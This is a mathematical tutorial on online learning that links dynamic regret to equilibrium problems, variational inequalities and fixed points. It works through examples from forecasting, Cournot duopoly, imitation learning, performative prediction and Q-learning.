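# Equilibrium problems in learning dynamics: variational inequalities, iterative algorithms and dynamic regret

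## Online learning, regret and equilibrium: the basic ideas

Online learning is the part of machine learning theory that studies repeated decisions. A learner makes a decision, observes its loss, and adjusts before deciding again. The losses need not follow any fixed pattern, so theorists judge the learner by its regret, which is how much more it lost than it would have with hindsight. Equilibrium theory is a separate subject with roots in mechanics and game theory. It studies states of a physical body, a market or a game in which no force or incentive pushes for change.

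Online learning and equilibrium problems are connected when the learner's decisions alter its future losses. The decision with the lowest loss then changes as the learner moves, so the learner cannot simply search for it. It can instead search for an equilibrium, which is a decision that is still the best one after it has affected the losses.

### Decide, pay, update

In each round t, the learner picks a decision x_t from a set X that is closed, bounded and convex (the line segment between any two points of X stays inside X). It does so before it knows the loss function ℓ_t, which assigns a loss to every decision in X. The learner then incurs the loss ℓ_t(x_t) and receives feedback, which it uses to choose x_{t+1}. Depending on the version, the feedback is the whole function ℓ_t, its gradient at x_t, or only the value ℓ_t(x_t).

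Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019) opens with a guessing game of this kind. In each round, the learner guesses a number x_t in the interval X = [0, 1], an opponent reveals a number y_t, and the learner's loss is (x_t − y_t)². If the guess is 0.2 and the number is 0.6, the loss is 0.16.

Most of the theory needs convex losses. A loss is convex if the straight line between two points of its graph never runs below the graph. With y = 0.6, the guesses 0 and 1 cost 0.36 and 0.16, an average of 0.26, while the guess halfway between them costs only 0.01. Convexity also puts every tangent line below the graph, and this is the property that the proofs use. Write g_t for the gradient of ℓ_t at x_t. Then for any other decision u,

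ℓ_t(x_t) − ℓ_t(u) ≤ ⟨g_t, x_t − u⟩,

so the gradient at the point the learner played limits how much better any alternative could have been. At the guess 0.2 the gradient is 2(0.2 − 0.6) = −0.8, and for u = 0.6 the inequality reads 0.16 ≤ 0.32.

The learner also uses the gradient to update its guess, moving from x_t to x_t − ηg_t, where η is the step size. With η = 0.25, the guess moves from 0.2 to 0.4. A step may land outside X. For example, from the guess 0.9, with y = 0.1 and η = 0.6, it lands on −0.06. The learner then moves to the nearest point of X, here 0, which is called the projection onto X. If X were the disc of radius 1 in the plane, the projection would move the point (1.2, 1.6) to (0.6, 0.8).

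Step plus projection makes up online gradient descent, which Zinkevich (2003), in *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent*, introduced. The proof that it works is short. Projection never increases the distance to a point of X, so for any fixed u in X

‖x_{t+1} − u‖² ≤ ‖x_t − u‖² − 2η⟨g_t, x_t − u⟩ + η²‖g_t‖².

By the tangent inequality, the inner product is at least as large as the learner's excess loss over u in that round. A round in which the learner does much worse than u therefore also moves it closer to u, up to the small last term. Distance cannot be negative, so the number of such rounds is limited. Summing over T rounds bounds the total excess loss by D²/(2η) + ηL²T/2, where D is the diameter of X and L is the largest gradient norm. Choosing η = D/(L√T) makes this bound DL√T.

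In the guessing game D is 1 and L is 2, so over 10,000 rounds the excess is at most 200, or 0.02 a round. That step size requires the learner to know T in advance. Another textbook, *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019), removes this requirement by using step sizes that shrink like 1/√t, which keep the excess within 1.5·DL√T for every T. Sometimes a better bound is available. Orabona shows that guessing the average of all past numbers gives a total loss at most 4 + 4 ln T above that of the best fixed guess, or about 41 over the same 10,000 rounds.

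### Static and dynamic regret

The comparison with one fixed u is the older yardstick, static regret:

Σ ℓ_t(x_t) − min over x in X of Σ ℓ_t(x).

Dynamic regret moves the minimum inside the sum, so that the benchmark may change its decision every round:

Σ ℓ_t(x_t) − Σ min over x in X of ℓ_t(x).

Dynamic regret is always at least as large as static regret, because the changing benchmark never loses more than the fixed one. Some authors, including Orabona, use "dynamic regret" for the comparison with any chosen sequence of decisions, but here it always means the comparison with the best decision in each round. For either measure, the goal is sublinear regret, which grows more slowly than T, so that the average regret per round goes to zero.

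Static regret can grow slowly while dynamic regret grows linearly, as an example with two alternating losses shows. Let X be the interval from −1 to 1, and let the loss be x in odd rounds and −x in even rounds. Over an even number T of rounds, every fixed decision has total loss 0. Online gradient descent, starting from 0 with step η, moves to −η after round 1, returns to 0 after round 2, and repeats this cycle. Its loss is 0 in odd rounds and η in even ones. With η = 2/√T its static regret is √T, which is 100 over 10,000 rounds. But the best decision in each round has loss −1, so the dynamic regret is 10,100. The learner's loss exceeds that of the best decision by at least 1 in every round, which static regret does not measure.

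A learner that noticed the alternation could play −1, 1, −1, 1 and have zero dynamic regret. To force high dynamic regret on every learner, the losses must be unpredictable. Suppose an adversary waits for x_t and then picks whichever of the losses x and −x equals |x_t| at x_t. The learner's loss is never below 0, while the best decision in that round has loss −1, so dynamic regret over T rounds is at least T whatever algorithm the learner uses. The adversary can also ignore x_t and choose between the two losses by tossing a fair coin each round. The learner's expected loss is then 0 wherever it plays, and its expected dynamic regret is exactly T. Online gradient descent still keeps its static regret below 2√T against both adversaries.

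Lee, Laskey and colleagues (2018) make the same point in *Dynamic Regret Convergence Analysis and an Adaptive Regularization Algorithm* with the loss (θ − X_n)², where X_n is a fresh uniform draw between −10 and 10. The smallest possible loss in each round is 0, but a learner that has seen only past draws has an expected loss of at least 33.3, the variance of X_n. Its expected dynamic regret therefore grows by at least that much per round.

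Any positive result on dynamic regret therefore needs an assumption about how the losses change. According to *Dynamic Regret of Convex and Smooth Functions* (2020), the assumption usually concerns either the sequence of best decisions or the sequence of loss functions. Path length, the total distance the best decision travels, is a measure of the first kind. A measure of the second kind is the total change in the loss functions between rounds. For this second measure, *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2013) proves that if the total change may be proportional to T, every policy has dynamic regret proportional to T in the worst case, while if it is sublinear, some policy has sublinear dynamic regret. *Bandits in Flux* (2026) treats the two measures as complementary.

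Their paper also shows that a single change in the loss can separate the two benchmarks. On X from −1 to 2, let the loss be x² for the first half of the rounds and x² − 2x for the second half. The best decision is 0 in the first half and 1 in the second, for a total loss of −T/2. The best fixed decision is 0.5, for a total loss of −T/4. A learner with zero static regret would therefore have dynamic regret of T/4. Here, though, the learner can reduce this gap, because the loss stays the same after the switch.

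Whether dynamic regret is worth using depends on the application. Lee and colleagues study robots that learn to imitate a supervisor, and give the example of a car that must handle both easy lane-following and dangerous near-collisions. Low static regret may mean only that the car does well on average, with good lane-following making up for poor collision avoidance. Low dynamic regret means that it does about as well as it can in the situations it encounters.

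### Two reasons why the best decision moves

So far, an opponent could choose the losses without restriction. Outside such worst cases, the best decision changes over time for one of two reasons, which require different mathematics.

Sometimes the learner's own decisions change the loss. Suppose a concert hall publishes a forecast x of the share of seats that will fill, and a high forecast draws people in, so that the share that fills is 0.3 + 0.5x. The hall's loss is the squared error of its forecast. If the hall first forecasts 0 and then always repeats the last observed share, its forecasts are 0, 0.3, 0.45, 0.525, 0.5625 and so on towards 0.6, where the forecast comes true. The loss function changes every round, but only because the forecast does. Each forecast misses 0.6 by half as much as the one before, so the total dynamic regret never exceeds 0.12.

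Robot imitation learning has the same structure. The robot's current policy (its rule for choosing actions) determines which states it visits, and the supervisor's corrections in those states determine the loss. Lee and colleagues observe that a robot that never updated its policy would face the same loss in every round.

In other cases the world changes by itself. Suppose the concert hall's audience also grows by 0.01 of the seats each round for reasons unrelated to the forecasts. The share of seats filled then rises even if the hall keeps publishing the same forecast, and the self-confirming forecast rises by 0.02 a round until it reaches 1.

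Holding the decision still is thus a test that separates the two causes, and Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Online Learning with Continuous Variations*, build it into a definition. They let the gradient of the loss at any given point change between rounds by at most

β‖x_t − x_{t−1}‖ + a_t.

The β term vanishes when the learner stops moving, and a_t accounts for outside changes. In the concert hall β is 1, and a_t is 0 without audience growth and 0.02 with it. When a_t is 0 in every round, finding where the learner can come to rest is an equilibrium problem. When the a_t do not vanish, there is in general no fixed resting place, and the learner has to track a moving target. Many real systems both respond to the learner and change for outside reasons.

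### Four descriptions of a point of rest

A fixed point of a map T from X to itself is a point x* with T(x*) = x*. In the concert hall example, T(x) = 0.3 + 0.5x is the best forecast for the situation that the forecast x creates, and the fixed point of T is 0.6.

A Nash equilibrium is a fixed point for several decision-makers, a profile of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. In Cournot's duopoly, the classic example, two firms choose outputs q₁ and q₂, the price is 1 − q₁ − q₂, and production is free. If each firm makes 1/3, each earns 1/9, and neither can earn more by changing only its own output. A Nash equilibrium need not be good for the players as a group. Here, both firms would earn more, 1/8 each, if each made 1/4. That pair is not an equilibrium, because either firm could then raise its profit to 9/64 by increasing its own output to 3/8.

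A variational inequality replaces the best response with a gradient. Let F be the operator, the map that gives at each x the gradient the learner sees there. The problem is to find x* in X such that

⟨F(x*), x − x*⟩ ≥ 0 for every x in X.

Geometrically, the inequality requires every arrow from x* to another point of X to make an angle of 90 degrees or less with the gradient, which is the direction in which the loss rises. No feasible direction therefore lowers the loss, as long as the situation stays as x* made it. If x* lies in the interior of X, there are arrows in all directions, so the gradient must be zero. In the concert hall example, F(x) = x − 0.6, which is zero at 0.6. If the hall could not publish a forecast above 0.5, the solution would be 0.5, where the gradient is −0.1. A higher forecast would lower the loss, but only lower forecasts are allowed. For the two firms, F is the vector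 of gradients of their losses (their negative profits), (2q₁ + q₂ − 1, q₁ + 2q₂ − 1), which is zero at q₁ = q₂ = 1/3.

An equilibrium problem is the most general of the four. Given a function Φ of two decisions, with Φ(x, x) never negative, it asks for x* in X such that

Φ(x*, x) ≥ 0 for every x in X.

Φ(x, x′) can be read as the change in loss from switching from x to x′ in the situation that x brings about. The condition then means that no switch reduces the loss. In the concert hall example, a forecast of 0 is not an equilibrium because Φ(0, 0.3) is −0.09. A forecast of 0.6 is an equilibrium because Φ(0.6, x′) = (x′ − 0.6)² is never negative.

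The other three are special cases of this form. Setting Φ(x, x′) = ⟨F(x), x′ − x⟩ gives the variational inequality. A fixed-point problem is the variational inequality with F(x) = x − T(x), because taking x′ = T(x*) at a solution x* gives −‖T(x*) − x*‖² ≥ 0, so T(x*) = x*. For a game, let Φ(x, x′) be the sum over players of the increase in each one's loss if that player alone switched from its part of x to its part of x′. If some player could gain by switching alone, an x′ that changes only that player's part would make Φ negative.

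### When a solution exists

Cheng and colleagues quote the basic existence result from Bianchi and Schaible. If X is compact (closed and bounded) and convex, and Φ is continuous in its first argument and convex in its second, the equilibrium problem has at least one solution. For such an X, a variational inequality has a solution if F is continuous, and every continuous map from X to itself has a fixed point.

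Without these conditions, an equilibrium may not exist. On an unbounded line, a learner whose gradient always equals 1 moves down forever. Without continuity, a hall could fill completely whenever the forecast attendance is below one half and stay empty otherwise, so every forecast would be wrong. Without convexity, the set could be a ring, and a quarter turn of a ring leaves no point fixed.

Convexity in the second argument also matters. Let X = [0, 1] and Φ(x, x′) = −(x′ − x)², so that the learner always gains by moving. The equilibrium problem then has no solution, but the gradient in x′ is zero at x′ = x for every x, so every point of X solves the variational inequality. The two problems have the same solutions when losses are convex in the decision. Without convexity, a solution of the variational inequality may be only a point where the gradient vanishes.

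The theorem establishes only that a solution exists. There may be many solutions (if F is zero everywhere, every point of X is one), and the theorem gives no method for finding any of them.

### Where the notions come from

Variational inequalities began in mechanics. In 1959 Antonio Signorini asked what shape an elastic body takes when it rests on a rigid, frictionless surface. The body may lift off the surface but cannot sink into it, and which parts will touch is not known beforehand. These one-sided constraints lead to inequalities, whereas fixed supports would give equations. Gaetano Fichera solved the problem in 1963. Guido Stampacchia, who came to similar inequalities from partial differential equations, coined the name and developed the general theory with Jacques-Louis Lions in the mid-1960s.

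Much of the rest came from game theory. J. B. Rosen proved in 1965 that a game has a Nash equilibrium if each player's payoff is concave in its own strategy and the strategies come from a compact convex set, and gave conditions under which the equilibrium is unique. Ky Fan's 1972 minimax inequality covers the general case, and applying it to −Φ gives the existence result above almost immediately. Bianchi and Schaible's 1996 paper studied equilibrium problems in the form used here, along with the monotonicity conditions that make them tractable.

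Regret has a separate history, which Orabona traces to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1951 and to James Hannan, who in 1957 designed a repeated-game strategy whose average regret tends to zero. Geoffrey Gordon formulated the convex version in 1999. Zinkevich named it online convex programming, illustrated it with a factory that must decide what to make before the value of the goods is known, and applied his gradient method to repeated games in the same paper.

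## Writing a learning process as an equilibrium problem

In the concert hall example, the forecast x both influences how many people come and is the guess whose error the loss measures. To write this or any other learning process as an equilibrium problem, we separate these two roles in the loss.

A function of two decisions, called a bifunction, does this. Let f_x(x′) be the loss of decision x′ in the situation that results from playing x. For the concert hall, f_x(x′) = (x′ − 0.3 − 0.5x)². Cheng and colleagues call x the query argument and x′ the decision argument. In round t the learner plays x_t, so its loss function for that round is f_{x_t} and it incurs the loss f_{x_t}(x_t).

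### The procedure

1. Name the decision x and the set X it comes from. It may be a forecast, the parameters of a model, or the strategies of all the players in a game.
2. Ask what the decision changes: the data the learner will see, the problem an opponent faces, or the target of a regression.
3. Write the loss with x wherever the decision shapes the situation and x′ wherever the loss evaluates the decision. The result is f_x(x′).
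4. Hold x fixed, differentiate in x′, and only then set x′ = x. This gives the operator F(x) = ∇f_x(x), where ∇ always means the gradient in the decision argument. Subtraction gives Φ(x, x′) = f_x(x′) − f_x(x).

If every f_x is convex, F and Φ have the same solutions, namely the decisions x* that minimise f_{x*}.

A regression whose target moves with the prediction makes a convenient running example. Let X = [−1, 1] and

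f_x(x′) = ½(x′ − b − cx)², with b = 0.2 and c = 0.5.

The learner predicts a number that would be b if it predicted 0, and each unit added to the prediction raises the number by c. The derivative in x′ is x′ − b − cx, and setting x′ = x gives

F(x) = (1 − c)x − b = 0.5x − 0.2.

F(x) is zero at x* = b/(1 − c) = 0.4, the only equilibrium, where Φ(0.4, x′) = ½(x′ − 0.4)² is never negative. At any other point, the learner could reduce its loss by changing only its decision argument, and the gap ρ(x) = f_x(x) − min f_x is the largest possible reduction. In this example, the gap equals ½F(x)².

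| Prediction x | Target b + cx | F(x) | Gap ρ(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.3 | −0.7 | 0.245 |
| 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.045 |

### Continuous online learning

The procedure needs an f, but an arbitrary sequence of losses may not have one. Cheng and colleagues therefore define continuous online learning by two conditions on the opponent, meaning whatever produces the losses. The opponent must return the same loss function f_x every time the learner plays x, and for each fixed x′, the gradient ∇f_x(x′) must change continuously with x. The learner does not know f, and the opponent need not fix f in advance. It can choose f_x when the learner first plays x, provided that it returns the same f_x whenever the learner plays x again. The opponent can therefore adapt to the learner's current decision, but not to the round number or to earlier decisions.

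The two adversaries that forced linear dynamic regret in the earlier examples each violate one condition. The one that tosses a coin between the losses x and −x can give different losses for the same decision. The one that picks the worse loss after seeing the learner's decision is consistent, since its bifunction is f_x(x′) = x′ for positive x and −x′ for negative x. But its gradient F jumps from −1 to 1 as x passes 0, so F is never zero and no equilibrium exists. If F instead rose steadily from −1 at x = −0.1 to 1 at x = 0.1, it would be zero at x = 0, and a learner that played 0 would have no regret.

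### Why the noise goes into the feedback

The same-loss condition seems to rule out randomness. A robot that runs the same policy twice will visit somewhat different states, and a bank that uses the same credit model for two months will see different applicants. Cheng and colleagues deal with this by defining f_x as the expected loss and putting the randomness into what the learner observes. With gradient feedback, the learner receives

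g_t = ∇f_{x_t}(x_t) + ξ_t,

where ξ_t is a bounded error, either random or chosen by an adversary. Lee, Goldberg and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Online Learning and New Insights to Online Imitation Learning*, compare this to the noisy gradient oracles of convex optimisation, where the function is fixed and only the measurements of its slope are random. They also point out that taking expectations tends to smooth the loss, so that continuity often comes with the definition.

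The choice between sampled and expected losses decides whether low dynamic regret is possible. For the earlier loss (θ − X_n)², no learner could achieve low dynamic regret against the sampled losses, because the benchmark depends on the random draw X_n, which the learner cannot know in advance. The expected loss is θ² + 33.3, which has its minimum at 0 in every round, so a learner that plays 0 has zero dynamic regret. The sampled gradient 2θ − 2X_n is the expected loss's gradient 2θ plus noise with mean zero.

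However, a regret bound of this kind applies to expected losses and does not limit the loss in any particular round. The feedback term also cannot account for a real change in the problem. If the distribution of X_n drifts for external reasons, the expected loss changes, and a single bifunction no longer describes the process.

### Optimisation, games and fixed points

Minimising a convex function h is the simplest case, because the decision doesn't change the objective. For every x, f_x(x′) = h(x′), so F(x) = ∇h(x) and Φ(x, x′) = h(x′) − h(x). An equilibrium is a minimiser of h.

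Cheng and colleagues also list a linear version of f, f_x(x′) = ⟨∇h(x), x′⟩, for which Φ(x, x′) = ⟨∇h(x), x′ − x⟩. It has the same F and so the same equilibria, but a different gap. With h(x) = x² on [−1, 1], the decision 0.5 has a gap of 0.25 in the original version. In the linear version, f_{0.5}(x′) = x′, so the gap is 0.5 − (−1) = 1.5. The choice of f therefore affects how much dynamic regret a learner accumulates on its way to the same equilibrium.

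In a saddle-point problem, one player chooses u to make φ(u, v) small and another chooses v to make it large, where φ is convex in u and concave in v. The decision is the pair x = (u, v), and each half of it changes the problem that the other player faces. The minimiser's loss is φ and the maximiser's is −φ, so

f_x(x′) = φ(u′, v) − φ(u, v′), F(x) = (∇_u φ(u, v), −∇_v φ(u, v)).

Since f_x(x) = 0, Φ is the same function as f. Exchanging x and x′ only reverses its sign, so Φ(x′, x) = −Φ(x, x′). This property, called skew-symmetry, makes the problem monotone (Bigi, Castellani and colleagues, 2012, *Recent advances in equilibrium problems*). A bifunction is monotone when Φ(x, x′) + Φ(x′, x) is never positive, and here the sum is always zero. The bifunction h(x′) − h(x) is also skew-symmetric.

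For φ(u, v) = uv, the formulas give Φ(x, x′) = u′v − uv′ and F(x) = (v, −u). *On fixed point approach to equilibrium problem* (Muu and Le, 2021) studies this operator on the whole plane and shows that the origin is the only solution. At any other point (u, v), the direction (−v, u) has a negative inner product with F, equal to −(u² + v²), so that point is not a solution.

For a game with N players, let x_i be player i's own action, x_{−i} the actions of all the others, and ℓ_i the loss of player i, convex in x_i. Then

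f_x(x′) = Σ ℓ_i(x_i′, x_{−i}),

where the sum runs over the players and each term changes one player's action only. The operator F stacks the players' gradients, each with respect to that player's own action, as Cai and Zheng (2023), in *Doubly Optimal No-Regret Learning in Monotone Games*, write it. The function Φ(x, x′) = Σ [ℓ_i(x_i′, x_{−i}) − ℓ_i(x)] is known as the Nikaido–Isoda function.

The gap of a game is the sum of what the players could each gain by switching alone. In Cournot's duopoly, if both firms produce 1/4, each could gain 1/64, so the gap is 1/32. Cai and Zheng also use the gap of the linear version, the largest value of ⟨F(x), x − x′⟩ over x′, which is never smaller than the original gap. With outputs between 0 and 1, this linear gap is 3/8 at the same point.

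Writing a game as an equilibrium problem requires that each player's options do not depend on what the others do. This fails when two firms share a pipeline, for example, because the amount one can ship depends on how much the other ships. Bigi, Castellani and colleagues (2012), in *Existence and solution methods for equilibria*, note that the equilibrium format cannot express such games in general. Solving the problem with the Nikaido–Isoda function and the shared constraint finds only some of their equilibria, called normalised equilibria.

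For a fixed-point problem with a map T from X to itself, take

f_x(x′) = ½‖x′ − T(x)‖², F(x) = x − T(x).

Expanding the square gives Φ(x, x′) = ⟨x − T(x), x′ − x⟩ + ½‖x′ − x‖². The earlier translation used only the inner product, as Bigi and colleagues do. The extra squared term does not change the solutions. The running example uses T(x) = 0.2 + 0.5x.

Conversely, any equilibrium problem with convex losses becomes a fixed-point problem if T(x) is the set of minimisers of f_x. Muu and Le point out that this set may contain many points. In the game uv, every point of the square [−1, 1]² minimises f_x when x is the origin, but when x is (0.01, 0.01) the only minimiser is the corner (−1, 1). They therefore minimise λf_x(x′) + ½‖x′ − x‖² instead, with λ positive. This function has exactly one minimiser for each x, and the fixed points of the map from x to that minimiser are the solutions of the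 original problem.

### Learners that change their own data

In imitation learning, the decision is the vector θ of the parameters of the robot's policy. Let d(θ) be the distribution of the states that the robot visits under θ, and c(s, θ′) the mismatch between policy θ′ and the supervisor in state s. Then

f_θ(θ′) = E[c(s, θ′)], F(θ) = E[∇c(s, θ)], Φ(θ, θ′) = E[c(s, θ′) − c(s, θ)],

where s has distribution d(θ) in all three. Lee and colleagues call θ the distribution-generating parameter and θ′ the evaluation parameter.

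Suppose a car has a single steering correction θ between 0 and 1. The supervisor would apply 0 at the centre of the lane and 1 at the edge, and the car spends a share 0.5 − 0.3θ of its time at the edge. With squared error,

f_θ(θ′) = (0.5 + 0.3θ)θ′² + (0.5 − 0.3θ)(θ′ − 1)²,

so F(θ) = 2.6θ − 1 and the equilibrium is about 0.385. Behaviour cloning, which trains only on the supervisor's own driving, replaces d(θ) with the supervisor's distribution. If the supervisor never leaves the centre, cloning gives θ = 0, and the car then spends half its time at the edge with no correction at all.

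The split also matches what a robot can measure. To estimate f_θ, the robot runs policy θ, records the states and asks the supervisor for the right action in each. It can then evaluate any θ′ on the same states without another run. DAgger (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) repeats this process, each time choosing the policy that minimises the sum of the losses collected so far. How d(θ) changes with θ is much harder to estimate, because it depends on the robot's unknown dynamics.

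Retraining a predictive model has the same form when people act on the predictions. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that charges applicants more when its model rates them as risky, which makes them more likely to default. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that follows from using model θ. With ℓ(Z; θ′) as the loss of model θ′ on a data point Z,

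f_θ(θ′) = E[ℓ(Z; θ′)], F(θ) = E[∇ℓ(Z; θ)], Φ(θ, θ′) = E[ℓ(Z; θ′) − ℓ(Z; θ)],

with Z drawn from D(θ). A model at equilibrium, which Perdomo and colleagues call performatively stable, is one that retraining on its own data leaves unchanged.

Fitted Q-iteration is a method of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. The decision is a function Q(s, a) that estimates the total future reward of taking action a in state s, where the discount factor γ, below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The agent fits a new function to the reward r it receives plus γ times the value of the best action in the next state s⁺, as the current Q estimates it. The bifunction is

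f_Q(Q′) = E[(Q′(s, a) − r(s, a) − γ max Q(s⁺, a⁺))²],

with the maximum over the next action a⁺. The query Q sets the regression target and, if the agent acts on Q, also determines which states and actions appear in the data. For each pair (s, a), F(Q) is 2(Q(s, a) − r(s, a) − γE[max Q(s⁺, a⁺)]) times the frequency of that pair. Φ(Q, Q′) is, as always, f_Q(Q′) − f_Q(Q).

With one state, one action, a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, the bifunction is (Q′ − 1 − 0.9Q)² and the equilibrium is Q = 10. This bifunction has the form of the running example on a larger set. With several actions, continuity can fail, because an agent that always takes the highest-rated action can switch abruptly when two ratings cross, which makes the distribution of its data jump. Cheng and colleagues also allow a fixed data distribution, which avoids the jump. The target is still continuous in Q because the maximum is.

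### Common mistakes

Setting x′ = x before differentiating gives the gradient of f_x(x), the loss that the learner actually incurs as a function of its decision. This is a reasonable thing to minimise, but its minimum is generally not an equilibrium. Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin. A feature X is 1 or −1, the outcome is 1 with probability ½ + μX + εθX and otherwise 0, and the model predicts ½ + θX. With squared loss,

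f_θ(θ′) = (θ′ − μ − εθ)² + ¼ − (μ + εθ)².

The derivative in θ′ at θ′ = θ is 2((1 − ε)θ − μ), which is zero at the equilibrium θ = μ/(1 − ε). Setting θ′ = θ before differentiating gives the loss ¼ + (1 − 2ε)θ² − 2μθ, which is smallest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = ε = 0.2, the equilibrium is 0.25 and the minimizer is 0.333. The minimizer has the lower loss, 0.183 against 0.1875, but retraining would move the model from 0.333 to 0.267 and then further towards 0.25.

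The last two terms of f_θ(θ′) cause the difference. They depend only on the query argument, so they affect neither F nor Φ, but they affect which θ minimises f_θ(θ). The learner lowers them by making the coin more predictable. The mistake of minimising f_θ(θ) doesn't show up in the running example, because the loss there is zero only at the equilibrium, so 0.4 also minimises f_x(x). In the duopoly, the same mistake means minimising the firms' total loss over both outputs, which leads to a cartel's output, such as 1/4 each, instead of the Nash equilibrium.

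Sign errors can arise when some players maximise. Turning every objective into a loss before differentiating prevents them, and Cai and Zheng accordingly write a zero-sum game with losses φ and −φ. For φ = uv, where u minimises and v maximises, the correct operator is (v, −u). Stacking the partial derivatives of φ without changing any signs gives (v, u), the operator of a game in which both players minimise uv. On the square [−1, 1]², the variational inequality for (v, u) has a solution at u = 1, v = −1, where the maximiser's payoff is −1 but would rise to 1 if it switched to v = 1.

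The remaining mistake is to treat a process with memory as if only the current decision mattered. Suppose that the target z_t in a regression follows

z_t = 0.1 + 0.25x_t + 0.5z_{t−1}, starting from z_0 = 0.

In the first round the target is 0.1 + 0.25x, which equals x at 0.133. If the learner keeps playing 0.133, the target rises towards 0.267. For any constant x the target settles at 0.2 + 0.5x, so the resting point is 0.4, as in the running example. The same x_t can produce different losses in different rounds, which violates the first condition of continuous online learning. Cheng and colleagues leave losses that depend on the history of decisions for future work.

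A bifunction f can describe the process only if earlier decisions don't affect the current loss. A simple check is to repeat a decision for several rounds and see whether the average loss keeps changing. If it changes and then settles, the learner can wait for it to settle before each update, which restores a bifunction but slows learning. The learner itself can use memory without changing f, as DAgger does when it trains on all its past data. A robot that starts every run from the same distribution of positions satisfies the condition, while one that resumes wherever the last run ended may not.

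## Why low dynamic regret and reaching an equilibrium are the same task

In continuous online learning, the learner's dynamic regret for round n is f_{x_n}(x_n) − min f_{x_n}, which is the gap ρ(x_n). Over N rounds (T will stand for a map from here on), dynamic regret is therefore a sum of gaps:

ρ(x_1) + ρ(x_2) + … + ρ(x_N).

Every gap is nonnegative, and a gap is zero exactly when the decision is an equilibrium. The learner can therefore keep the sum small only by playing decisions that nearly solve the equilibrium problem in most rounds.

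Cheng and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem. Suppose that X is compact and convex, that every f_x is convex and continuous, and that the gradient ∇f_x(x′) changes continuously with x. Then the following four tasks are equivalent:

1. achieving sublinear dynamic regret when the losses come from f;
2. solving the variational inequality with F(x) = ∇f_x(x);
3. solving the equilibrium problem with Φ(x, x′) = f_x(x′) − f_x(x);
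4. finding a fixed point of T, where T(x) is the set of decisions that minimise f_x.

### The proof

The last three tasks have the same solutions. Let x* solve the variational inequality. Because f_{x*} is convex, its graph lies above its tangent at x*, so for every x in X

f_{x*}(x) ≥ f_{x*}(x*) + ⟨F(x*), x − x*⟩ ≥ f_{x*}(x*).

Hence Φ(x*, x) is never negative, and x* solves the equilibrium problem. So x* minimises f_{x*}, which means that x* belongs to T(x*) and is a fixed point. If x* minimises f_{x*}, then no direction that stays inside X lowers the loss at x*, which is the variational inequality again. Only the first step, from the variational inequality to the equilibrium problem, needs convexity, and it fails for the earlier example Φ(x, x′) = −(x′ − x)².

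The gap links these solutions to regret. It serves as a residual, a number that measures how badly a point fails to solve a problem. A learner that sees the whole function f_x can compute its gap in polynomial time by minimising a convex function.

Suppose first that the learner's decisions converge to an equilibrium x*. Let x̄ be a minimiser of f_x. By the tangent inequality, ρ(x) is at most ⟨F(x), x − x̄⟩. Replacing F(x) by F(x*) and x by x* adds an error term for each replacement:

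ρ(x) ≤ ⟨F(x*), x* − x̄⟩ + ‖F(x*)‖·‖x − x*‖ + ‖F(x) − F(x*)‖·D,

where D is the diameter of X. The first term is zero or negative, because x* solves the variational inequality. The other two go to zero as x approaches x*, because F is continuous. So the gaps ρ(x_n) tend to zero, and their average does too. That average is the dynamic regret divided by N, so the regret is sublinear.

Now suppose that the regret is sublinear, so the average of the first N gaps tends to zero. The smallest of these gaps is at most the average, so it also tends to zero. A learner that records the decision with the smallest gap so far therefore holds better and better approximate solutions. These decisions also approach the set of equilibria. They have limit points because X is compact, and at any limit point no switch can reduce the loss, because the gain from any particular switch changes continuously with x.

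A learner that receives only gradients cannot compute its gaps, so it cannot identify its best decision. It can instead pick a decision uniformly at random from the N rounds. The expected gap of that decision equals the regret divided by N, and at least half of the rounds have a gap no larger than twice this average.

The running example, f_x(x′) = ½(x′ − 0.2 − 0.5x)², shows both directions. A greedy learner always moves to the minimiser of the loss it has just faced, so x_{n+1} = 0.2 + 0.5x_n.

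| Round | Decision | Gap | Total dynamic regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.00125 | 0.02625 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.0003125 | 0.0265625 |

Each step halves the distance to the equilibrium at 0.4, which divides the gap by four. The total regret approaches 0.02/(1 − ¼), about 0.0267, and stays below 0.027 however long the learner plays.

### Which decisions converge

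The proof shows that the best decision so far approaches equilibrium, but not that the latest decision does. For example, when f_x(x′) = x′² on [−1, 1], the equilibrium is 0. Suppose a learner plays 1 in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and 0 in all other rounds. Its gap is 1 whenever it plays 1, and 0 otherwise. After 10,000 rounds its dynamic regret is 14, and each doubling of the number of rounds adds only 1, so the regret grows logarithmically even though the learner keeps returning to 1.

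Cheng, Lee and colleagues state in an appendix that if the average dynamic regret converges, the last iterate must converge to the solution set, since the gaps cannot be negative. The learner above is a counterexample. Their conclusion holds when the total regret stays bounded, as in the running example, because non-negative terms with a bounded sum must tend to zero. If the total regret grows without bound, however slowly, occasional bad rounds can keep occurring.

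*On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence* (Cai, Farina and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of convergence in games. Last-iterate convergence bounds the gap of the latest decision, random-iterate convergence bounds the average gap over all rounds, and best-iterate convergence bounds the smallest gap in any round. Each implies the next. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average gap is the sum of both players' dynamic regrets divided by the number of rounds, so sublinear dynamic regret is equivalent to random-iterate convergence.

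They also show that the three can differ greatly for an algorithm that people use. In optimistic multiplicative weights update, each player shifts probability towards actions that have done well, counting the most recent losses twice. In games with two actions per player and an equilibrium that uses all the actions, the smallest gap after N rounds is at most of order N^(−1/6), whatever the game. But for every N, the average gap in some game of this class is at least of order 1/log N. In these hard games, the gap stays above a fixed level for a long block of consecutive rounds. The theorem of Cheng and colleagues still holds, because the average gap goes to zero in any one game. The convergence is slower the closer the equilibrium comes to giving some action no probability, so no single polynomial rate covers all the games.

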